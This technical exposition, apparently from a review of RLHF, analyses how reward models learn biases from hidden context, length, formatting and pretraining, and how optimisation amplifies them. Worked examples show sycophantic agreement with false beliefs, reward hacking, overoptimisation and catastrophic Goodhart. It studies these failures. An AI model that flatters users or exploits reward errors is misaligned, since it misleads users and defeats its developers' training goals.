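Suppose instead that every rater reports a sincere and stable preference, but the preferences differ. The reward model sees the prompt and the answers but not who is choosing. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that influences the choice without appearing in the reward model's input *hidden context*, and prove that fitting a Bradley-Terry model averages over it in a specific way. The scores order the answers by their *Borda count*, named after a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point from each voter for every rival ranked lower. For a set of $n$ answers to one prompt, the Borda count of answer $a$ is its average probability of winning a comparison:

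$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} P(a \succ b),$$

where a comparison of $a$ with itself counts as one half. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers equally likely to come up, and scores that can take any value.

The proof is short. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{b} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b} P(a \succ b) = n\,\mathrm{BC}(a).$$

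The left side is the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to ensure that a solution exists, which leaves the order unchanged.)

The order by Borda count can differ from the order by average value. Consider two answers and two groups of raters:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
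|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters | 1 | 0 |
| 40% of raters | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 0.6 | 4.0 |

Suppose 60% of raters value answer A more than answer B, but the average value of B across all raters is nearly seven times as high. If each rater picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score. If the true reward is average value, the fitted scores are in the wrong order even though no rater made a mistake. A method that uses only the order of the scores would therefore also train the policy towards A.

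A better fitting method cannot fix this from comparisons alone. If the 10 in the table were a 1, every rater would still make the same choices, so the dataset would be identical, but the averages would be 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and A would actually be better. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that learns from comparisons with hidden context gets the order by average value wrong in some cases. Comparisons don't record how strongly people care, so that information would have to come from ratings or some other source.

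The example also depends on raters choosing without error. If each group instead chose with Bradley-Terry noise, the first group, with only 1 at stake, would pick A 73% of the time, while the second would almost always pick B. A would then win 44% of comparisons, and the reward model would correctly rank B first. Noisy choices carry some information about how strong preferences are, because people are less consistent about things that matter little to them. But a rater who already chooses B every time cannot express a stronger preference.

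With more than two answers, the Borda count can also contradict the majority. If the developers add an answer C that resembles B but is worse, the first group ranks the answers A, B, C and the second ranks them B, C, A. A still beats B 60% of the time. But B beats C every time, while A beats C only 60% of the time, so B's Borda count is higher. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.3 above A. The developers' choice of answers to compare has therefore changed the order of A and B, even though raters judge those two exactly as before.

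Pooling is less of a problem when disagreement is evenly spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores order answers by average value if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to each answer's value, and that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. The problem is worse when a few answers matter far more to some people than to others. They give the example of a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to score such information low, even though students who need the grant lose much more than the majority gains.

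This is a bias only if average value is the right target. Averaging requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A developer who wants each rater to count equally might consider A the correct choice in the 60/40 case. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, because they can lower a strong rival's score by ranking it last.

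In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues confirmed that fitted scores follow the Borda count. Each option was a number from 0 to 1. Every rater valued options below 0.8 at their own number. Above 0.8, half of the raters valued an option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero, so its average value still equalled its number. The option at 0.9 therefore had a higher average value than the option at 0.79, but it won only about 50% of its comparisons, while the option at 0.79 won 89%. In line with the Borda count, the fitted scores dropped for the options above 0.8, where raters disagreed.

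The researchers also measured the effect of pooling on real data. In HH-RLHF, raters judged helpfulness in one set of comparisons and harmlessness in another, so the criterion becomes hidden context when developers combine the two. They trained one reward model on each set and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

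| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined reward model preferred the harmful answer on a quarter of the jailbreaks, nearly seven times as often as the one trained on harmlessness alone. A harmful answer that does what the user asked is better on helpfulness but worse on harmlessness, and a single score must trade off the two. To check that this conflict was visible in the data, the researchers fitted models that assign each answer a distribution of values instead of one number. In one version, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in value on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. They attribute the rest to hidden context.

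### Features that accompany quality

A reward model can learn a bias even from raters who always choose the better answer. Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in 70% of pairs. The model can measure length exactly, but from content it can identify the better answer only 80% of the time, independently of length. The best prediction then adds log-odds of 1.39 for the answer whose content looks better and 0.85 for the longer answer. When the shorter answer looks better, it still scores higher, but by 0.54 rather than the 1.39 that content alone would give. On harder questions, where content identifies the better answer only 60% of the time, it adds just 0.41, so the longer answer scores 0.44 higher even when the shorter one looks better.

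The same bonus for length causes a size error on easy questions and can cause an order error on hard ones. Rewarding length is reasonable on the training data, where longer answers tend to be better, but not once a policy learns to write longer answers without making them better. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, describe this as the tendency of deep networks to exploit shortcut features. They see it as one of two main reasons why reward models generalise badly, along with noisy and inconsistent labels.

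Reward models can also learn to use agreement with the user as a shortcut. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset with many valid claims may correctly reward agreement and still teach the reward model to associate agreement with reward more broadly.

An early experiment showed that a reward model may take little of an answer's content into account. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) paired similar prompts that need different answers, such as questions about the primary colours in additive and in subtractive colour models. Reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave the higher score to the answer that belonged to the prompt 53.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, while people chose correctly 82.8% of the time. In ordinary training data both answers respond to the same prompt, so a reward model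 can often predict which one is preferred without checking closely whether it fits the question. Newer reward models are far more accurate on standard benchmarks, so this figure should not be applied to them.

#### Length

Researchers have reported a link between length and score for as long as RLHF has been used on language models. Lamparth and colleagues list reports from Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work on summarisation to studies published in 2026. The 2023 work of Singhal and colleagues is commonly cited. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) cites it for the observation that reward models often give long answers high scores regardless of how helpful they are.

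Fein and colleagues measured the rank correlation between length and score across the answers in RewardBench 2. It was 0.61 for an older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model that predates the chatbot era, and 0.27 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length. These figures pool answers to different prompts, whose scores share no common zero. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the absolute correlation averaged only 0.10 across five reward models. This smaller figure is more relevant to best-of-N and GRPO, which compare answers to the same prompt. It is still not a pure measure of bias, since a longer answer may be better, and it covers only the lengths that the sampled model already produces.

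Replacing preference data with a checklist of criteria (a rubric) does not necessarily remove the preference for length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of GRPO training with rubrics in which criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight. Longer answers to a prompt tended to satisfy more of these criteria, but not more of the criteria that require something to be absent. The choice of criteria makes such a rubric favour length, even without human comparisons.

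#### Formatting and position

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* measures formatting biases by counting the paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers in an answer. Separating a biased preference for formatting from a justified one is harder. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test set built for this purpose from Chatbot Arena votes. In every pair, one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but people clearly preferred the shorter one. A reward model that relies on length and formatting will get these pairs wrong.

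The order in which an answer presents information can also affect its score. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option between positions A and D in multiple-choice questions and varied its place in running text. All five of their reward models showed a position bias, with deviations of 2% to 28% across positions. The DeBERTa model strongly favoured the last option.

#### The style of particular models

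Language models have recognisable habits of writing, and a reward model can favour one model's habits over another's. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, tested this against human votes. Chatbot Arena's Elo ratings predict how often people should prefer one language model's answers to another's. Zhu and colleagues had reward models score many language models' answers to the 805 prompts of a benchmark called AlpacaEval, and worked out the win rate that the scores implied. With $P$ for the win rate that the Elo ratings predict and $\hat{P}$ for the one that the scores imply, their *mismatch degree* is

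$$\mathrm{MD} = \frac{|\hat{P} - P|}{\max(P,\, 1-P)}.$$

If people should prefer a model's answers 40% of the time and the reward model's scores imply 80%, the mismatch degree is $0.4/0.6 \approx 0.67$.

The scores generally rose with the Elo ratings, as they should. But some language models scored far too high, sometimes above much stronger ones. For one of these, a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, the mismatch degree against GPT-4o-mini ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 across five reward models. Zhu and colleagues chose this pair because its mismatch was the largest, so the figures are not typical. The overrated models had all undergone preference optimisation, which suggests that this training had given them features that reward models overvalue.

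The mismatch degree does not distinguish errors in the order of the scores from errors in the size of the gaps between them. To calculate $\hat{P}$, Zhu and colleagues applied the logistic function to each score gap and averaged the results. A reward model that ordered every pair correctly but doubled every gap would turn a 60% preference into 69% and so show a mismatch.

Fein and colleagues took a more general approach, measuring how probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model compared with a panel of others. This indicates how closely the answer resembles that model's writing. They then correlated this measure with the reward models' scores. The average correlation was weak, between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value, but for some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. They estimate that style is associated with 4% to 16% of the variance in score ranks in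 those cases and about 1% on average. They did not control for quality, so some of the association may arise because certain models write better answers.

### What the reward model inherits from pretraining

Because a reward model starts as a copy of a language model, some of its preferences may predate the comparison data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as a reply. They then used a word list validated by psychologists to compare words about *agency*, or individual achievement ("success", "skills"), with words about *communion*, or relationships ("love", "friends").

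Across 27 positively worded prompts, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. On 27 prompts about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations) and appeared at the top of the rankings, where they matter most for a policy trained to maximise reward. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based reward model, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for a Llama-based one.

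Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the language models themselves. The probabilities that Llama and Gemma assign to these words show the same split, both after instruction tuning and in the purely pretrained versions. They also compared the two families by inverting the solution of the RLHF objective. For any two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, one can calculate a reward that would turn the first into the second:

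$$r(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}.$$

The logarithm can be very large for junk tokens that neither model would produce, so the researchers weighted it by the token's average probability under the two models. With a small Gemma model as $\pi_1$ and a small Llama model as $\pi_2$, "Freedom" scored highest of the roughly 85,500 shared tokens for the "greatest thing" prompt. "Love" scored second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tried, and the gap was generally wider with larger models.

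Christian and colleagues ruled out differences in developers' preference data as the explanation for the split among the ten published reward models. They trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. On 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. On subsets of another dataset, the gap shrank as the number of comparisons grew, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000, but the choice of dataset made little difference.

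More data may not always remove a base model's leanings. The researchers' reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from both the Llama and the Gemma versions after 100,000 comparisons. A published pair of reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also differed markedly from each other. Their developers had used a method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

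These biases may persist because comparisons constrain only the scores of the answers they contain and of answers the network treats as similar. Few raters compare "freedom" with "love", so training does little to change how the network ranks them. There is no correct ranking of the two words, but when two reward models learn from identical comparisons and still rank them differently, the raters cannot have caused the difference, and at most one ranking can match what those raters would have chosen. Christian and colleagues' results concern the order of words, so discarding the sizes of the scores would not remove this inherited difference.

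## Why maximising a score enlarges its bias

A reward model's bias stays fixed once its training ends, but the share of the policy's answers that have the overrated feature can still grow. The growth depends on the reference policy, the score gap and the KL weight β, and one formula connects the three.

### The policy that maximises the objective

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The RLHF objective asks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

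$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_y \pi(y) = 1.$$

The standard derivation, which appears in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), adds the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

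The log-probability of an answer is therefore its reference log-probability, plus $r(y)/\beta$, plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalises. Shapira and colleagues show that any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, so the best policy is unique.

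Suppose a user states something false. The reference policy agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point higher than every correcting one. The odds of agreement start at 0.25. With β = 1, the formula multiplies them by $e \approx 2.72$, which gives 0.68, or a share of about 40%. With β = 1/3 and the same one-point gap, it multiplies them by $e^3 \approx 20$, and the share rises to about 83%.

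*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that practitioners typically choose smaller values of β than these, between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the share of agreement in the example would be 99.98%. A one-point gap corresponds to raters choosing agreement 73% of the time, so a moderate preference among raters becomes near-certainty in the policy.

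### The scale of the scores

Scores enter the formula only through the ratio $r/\beta$, so tripling every score has the same effect as cutting β to a third. If a second reward model always gives three times the first one's score, the two rank all answers identically and have the same ranking accuracy. But with β = 1, the first produces a policy that agrees with the user's mistake 40% of the time, and the second produces one that agrees 83% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues make the general point that two reward models can order every pair of answers the same way and still produce different policies. Best-of-N would give the same results with either model because it selects by order alone.

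A developer can undo a uniform change of scale by adjusting β, but uneven distortions are harder to fix. In the earlier example of randomly flipped labels, score gaps of 1.5 and 3.0 shrank to 1.12 and 1.83. At β = 1/3, the smaller gap multiplies the odds by 29 instead of 90, and the larger one by about 240 instead of 8,100. No single value of β restores both, even though the noise did not change the order of the answers.

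### Which behaviours become more common

Real answers do not fall into two groups with one score each. Shapira and colleagues prove a result that covers the general case. Let $g(x,y)$ measure any behaviour, for instance by equalling 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. Then the change in the average of $g$ between the reference policy and the best policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big).$$

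(Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so a larger β means stronger optimisation in their notation.) The covariance is positive if answers with the behaviour tend to have larger weights $e^{r/\beta}$ than answers without it. The result follows because the average of $g$ under the best policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the reference average of $e^{r/\beta}$. Subtracting $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]$ therefore leaves the covariance divided by $Z(x)$.

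When $g$ is either 0 or 1, the change becomes

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)},$$

where $p$ is the reference policy's rate of the behaviour, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of answers with and without it. In the 20% example at β = 1, this is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times (2.72 - 1)/1.34$, or about 0.20, which matches the rise from 20% to 40%.

Shapira and colleagues infer from the factor $p(1-p)$ that optimisation barely increases the error rate of a reference policy that assigns high probability to the correct facts and so almost never endorses the error. This holds when optimisation is mild. If the reference policy endorses the error 1% of the time, a one-point score advantage for endorsing it raises that share to 2.7% at β = 1, but to 99.6% at β = 0.1. With a one-point score gap, a low starting rate protects the policy only if it is small compared with $e^{-1/\beta}$.

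Under weak optimisation, meaning a large β, the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. The change in the behaviour is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(g, r) = \frac{p\,(1-p)}{\beta} \times \text{mean reward gap}.$$

Whether agreement rises or falls now depends only on which group has the higher average score. With a one-point gap and β = 10, the approximation and the exact formula both give a rise from 20% to 21.6%.

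Under strong optimisation, average scores do not determine whether the model endorses the user's belief more or less often. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every endorsing answer scores 1, while correcting answers usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. The table shows this case with 1% of correcting answers scoring 5, and adds the reverse case, where 1% of endorsing answers score 5, the rest score 0, and every correcting answer scores 1. In both cases, the reference policy endorses the user's belief 20% of the time.

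| β | Endorsement if a few corrections score 5 | Endorsement if a few endorsements score 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 14% |
| 1 | 22% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 0.8% | 88% |

In the last column, endorsing answers score 0.05 on average and correcting answers score 1. A developer who compared these averages would find no bias towards agreement, and mild training would appear to confirm this. Under stronger optimisation, high-scoring endorsements that made up 0.2% of the reference policy's answers come to dominate the policy's output. Shapira and colleagues' finding that endorsement had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts therefore predicts which way weak optimisation shifts the policy, but not necessarily which way strong optimisation does.

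They also prove a lemma that explains the reversal. As $1/\beta$ increases, the average of $g$ changes at a rate equal to the covariance of $g$ and $r$ under the policy at the current value of $1/\beta$, not under the reference policy. As the policy concentrates on high-scoring answers, its further changes depend more on differences among those answers.

### Errors among the best-scored answers

The same concentration makes some errors far more costly than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse a simple case. Measure the true quality of an answer by its percentile among the reference policy's answers, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the proxy scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 1. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of answers with score $u$, the average quality of the best policy is

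$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}.$$

The KL divergence from the reference policy depends on β but not on $q$, so the comparison between a good and a bad reward model is at equal distance from the reference. Consider one reward model that reverses the order of the worst half of the answers and another that reverses the best half. Each gets a quarter of all pairs wrong, so both have a ranking accuracy of 75%. Their effects on true quality are very different:

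| β | Correct scores | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1/4 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 1/10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 1/100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

The average proxy score equals the figure in the "correct scores" column for every reward model. With the best half reversed, the proxy score climbs steadily to 0.99, while true quality rises to 0.63 and then falls almost to the reference policy's 0.50. This is overoptimisation. Mild training raises true quality because the reward model still scores the better half of answers above the worse half, but strong training lowers it again because the policy concentrates on answers that the reward model wrongly scores highest.

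In Zhang and colleagues' calculations, a reward model that ranks just the top 10% of answers correctly soon approaches the best achievable win rate, even if it misgrades the rest. Their analysis assumes that a score depends only on an answer's true quality, so it leaves out any bonus for length or flattery that would give equally good answers different scores. The errors it does consider are all mistakes in ranking, so a method that used ranks instead of scores would still favour the wrong answers.

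### Preference collapse

In the cases above, the score was wrong. A policy can also over-represent one kind of answer when the score is right, meaning that the score exactly reproduces how often raters prefer each answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme form *preference collapse*, in which the minority's preference has almost no effect on the policy.

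Their simplest example has no KL penalty. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other, the first has a slightly higher score, and the policy that maximises the score gives the first answer every time. With a penalty, the outcome follows from the reweighting formula. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, the Bradley-Terry gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and therefore

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

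Suppose the reference policy gives both answers equally often. At β = 1, the trained policy matches the raters' preferences. At β = 0.1, it raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, so it gives an answer with a 70% preference more than 99% of the time. Slocum and colleagues calculate that an 80% preference becomes 99.9999%.

The reference policy is a second source of distortion, even at β = 1. If raters favour $y_1$ by 60 to 40 but the reference policy gives it only 10% of the time, the trained policy will give it 14% of the time. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference policy usually put nearly all of the pair's probability on one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because each additional token lowers a text's probability. A lopsided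 ratio between two texts need not reflect a lopsided ratio between two views, because a model can express the same view in countless wordings.

In a training run on Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the policy's preferences between paired answers diverged from the reward model's by 2.23 on a KL-based measure. For answers that were reasonably likely under the reference policy, Xiao and colleagues then replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, and the divergence fell to 1.57.

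Researchers disagree about whether to blame the KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues do, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising the expected score and treats the penalty as a counterweight. The 51/49 example supports the second diagnosis, since collapse is total when there is no penalty at all. But the first group has identified a real limitation of the penalty, which combines two terms:

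$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\, H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}\big].$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ rewards variety, and the other term rewards answers that are likely under the reference policy. A single β weights both terms, so a developer who lowers it to reduce the reference policy's influence also gives up variety. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy its own weight α. The share of raters $p$ then enters the policy as $p^{1/\alpha}$, so α = 1 preserves the raters' proportions apart from the influence of the reference policy.

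Whether collapse is a fault depends on why raters disagree. When they disagree about values or taste, a 70/30 split describes the population, and a policy that gives one side's answer more than 99% of the time misrepresents it. On a factual question, the 30% may be wrong, in which case users are better off if the policy nearly always gives the majority's answer. Slocum and colleagues accept that some overweighting of the majority can help in such cases because, like a majority vote, it averages out random mistakes. They cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, much of which is thought to be noise.

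### Extreme scores

Everything so far assumes that $Z(x)$ is finite. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when it is not. They write the score as $r = R + X$, the true reward plus an error, and ask how often the error is extremely large. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} e^{at}\,P(X > t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0.$$

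If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed in this sense, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is infinite for every β, and the objective has no best policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, for any target score and any positive limit on KL divergence from the reference policy, some policy reaches that score on average while staying within the limit.

Their proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold $t$, and raise the probability of an answer scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, leaving everything else in proportion. These answers score at least $t$, so they add about $c$ or more to the average score. The KL cost is approximately

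$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(r > t)}.$$

Let $c = 10$, and suppose first that scores exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, which is a heavy tail. At $t = 1{,}000$ the policy must raise this probability from one in a billion to $c/t$, or one in a hundred, which requires a KL divergence of about 0.15. At $t = 100{,}000$ the required divergence is about 0.0024, for at least the same gain in expected score. With the light tail $P(r > t) = e^{-t}$, the required divergence stays close to 10 however high the threshold, because $-\log P(r > t)$ grows in proportion to $t$.

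The policy in the heavy-tailed case gives its usual answers at least 99% of the time, so if true reward is light-tailed, average true reward barely changes. The enormous score comes almost entirely from error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after the adage that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Lowering the permitted KL divergence does not prevent it. A cap on how far training may raise the odds of any single answer would rule out the jump from one in a billion to one in a hundred, and according to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the result, it would still leave room for real improvement.

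Bounded scores would also prevent the failure, and the ranks of a fixed number of answers are bounded. Ranking therefore offers strong protection against heavy-tailed error, which is a type of size error. This protection has a drawback if true rewards are heavy-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose profits have been squeezed into a narrow range, so it has no reason to consider huge gains or losses.

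A test for heavy tails in real reward models used one based on Pythia 1.4B and another, Starling 7B-alpha. Each scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores on the random sequences and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were roughly normally distributed, which means they had light tails. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on the random sequences had heavy tails.

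Sampling seldom reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for the token sequences that Starling scores highest. The best one they found was so improbable under the Llama model that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13. Its average score would rise by less than 0.03. These results make catastrophic Goodhart an unlikely explanation for failures in ordinary RLHF. But they come from only two fairly small reward models, and a stronger search might have found higher scores.

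### Errors that depend on quality

Light tails do not make an error harmless. Under the best policy, answers with true reward $R$ gain weight in proportion to

$$e^{R/\beta} \times \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{X/\beta} \mid R\big].$$

The first factor is what a perfect reward model would give. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the second as an extra tilt, which depends on how the spurious part of the score varies with true quality. If this error is independent of quality, the second factor is the same at every level of $R$ and cancels when the distribution is renormalised. The policy then has the same distribution of true reward as it would under a perfect reward model at the same β, and the error only moves it further from the reference than necessary. Consistent with this, Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and true reward are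 independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, average true reward grows without bound as β approaches zero.

Sycophancy violates independence in the most damaging way, because the bonus goes to worse answers. But errors can do harm even if they average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true reward follows a standard normal distribution. Answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 have normal errors with mean zero and variance 4, and all other answers have no error. As selection for high scores becomes stricter, the average true reward of the selected answers returns to zero, because the highest scores belong to mediocre answers with large positive errors.

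The reweighting formula gives a similar reversal. The errors multiply the weight of mediocre answers by $e^{2/\beta^2}$, while a true reward of 3 multiplies an excellent answer's weight by $e^{3/\beta}$ compared with an answer at 0. At β = 1 the excellent answer has the larger factor, 20 against 7.4, but at β = 1/2 the mediocre one does, about 3,000 against 400. A reward model that is less reliable about some answers than others can therefore make a policy favour worse answers, even if it doesn't overrate them on average.

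### Selection and creation

Shapira and colleagues remark that optimisation can amplify biases but does not create them. This is consistent with the formula, in which an answer that has zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability after optimisation. One could therefore argue that maximisation is neutral and the fault lies entirely with the score. When the score is right, the exponential weight reduces a bad habit as strongly as it would otherwise spread it. If the reward model in the 20% example preferred correction by one point instead, agreement would fall to 8% at β = 1 and to 1.2% at β = 1/3.

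The objection is correct about the mechanism, and it narrows the claim that maximising a score enlarges its bias. Maximisation increases the behaviour with the higher total score. Suppose that correction scores 1.5 points higher than agreement on true quality, and a bias adds 1 point to agreement. Correction still scores 0.5 points higher overall, so at β = 1/3 agreement falls from 20% to 5%. Without the bias it would have fallen to 0.3%. A bias too small to reverse the order of the answers thus leaves the policy better than the reference, but worse than it could have been.

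Even if training only selects among answers the model could already produce, that does not limit the damage much, because a language model gives almost every text some probability. The high-scoring endorsements in the earlier table rose from 0.2% of answers to 88%, and a user who tried the model before and after training would reasonably call the behaviour new. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives a two-point example in which the reward predicts quality on the preference data, but optimising it lowers the rate of acceptable answers because the spurious feature relates differently to quality once the policy is in use.

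Sampling sets a more effective limit. The formula describes the result of perfect optimisation, which accounts for every possible answer, however rare. An actual training run learns only from the answers the policy generates, so an overrated answer with a probability of one in a billion will probably never receive a score.

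## How policy-gradient updates respond to reward errors

In practice, training moves the policy towards the ideal one in small steps, and each step depends on the answers the policy currently produces. So the same scoring error can have a large effect at one stage of training and almost none at another.

### Probability times advantage

Consider a policy with one adjustable number $\theta_y$, called a *logit*, for each possible answer $y$ to a single prompt, and let the probability of $y$ be proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. Raising $\theta_y$ makes $y$ more likely and takes probability from the other answers in proportion to how likely they are. The policy's average score $V$ then changes at the rate

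$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big) = \pi(y)\,A(y).$$

Policy-gradient training changes each answer's logit in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage, which is its score minus the policy's current average score. An overrated answer's logit therefore rises little if the policy rarely gives that answer, and it falls if the inflated score is still below the average.

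In an earlier example, 0.2% of the reference policy's answers endorsed the user's mistake and scored 5, the other endorsements scored 0, and the corrections, 80% of all answers, scored 1. The ideal policy at β = 1/2 endorses the mistake 88% of the time. However, training begins by making corrections more common. The average score at the start is 0.81, so if each group counts as one answer, the gradient on the rare endorsements' logit is 0.002 × 4.19 ≈ 0.008, and the gradient on the corrections' logit is 0.8 × 0.19 ≈ 0.15. The rare endorsements lose probability at first because the corrections' logit grows much faster.

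A neural network has no separate logit for each answer. Shang and colleagues give every answer a feature vector $\phi(y)$ and let its logit be the inner product of that vector with the policy's parameters. The logit of $y$ then changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{z \neq y} \pi(z)A(z)\,\langle \phi(z), \phi(y)\rangle.$$

Because of the second term, rewarding one flattering answer also raises the probability of others that the network represents similarly. Any particular 300-word text has a minute probability, so what matters for a language model is how often the policy produces flattering answers in general.

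### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues use this analysis to sort reward errors by their effect on how fast the true reward rises.

| Error | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores above the best one | Harmful | Training can end at the bad answer (reward hacking) |
| A bad but likely answer scores above average, though below the best | Harmful | The policy can get stuck on it |
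| An answer's wrong score is below the initial average | Benign | Its advantage is negative, so it attracts no probability |
| A very unlikely answer has a wrong score | Benign | Its low probability keeps its pull small |
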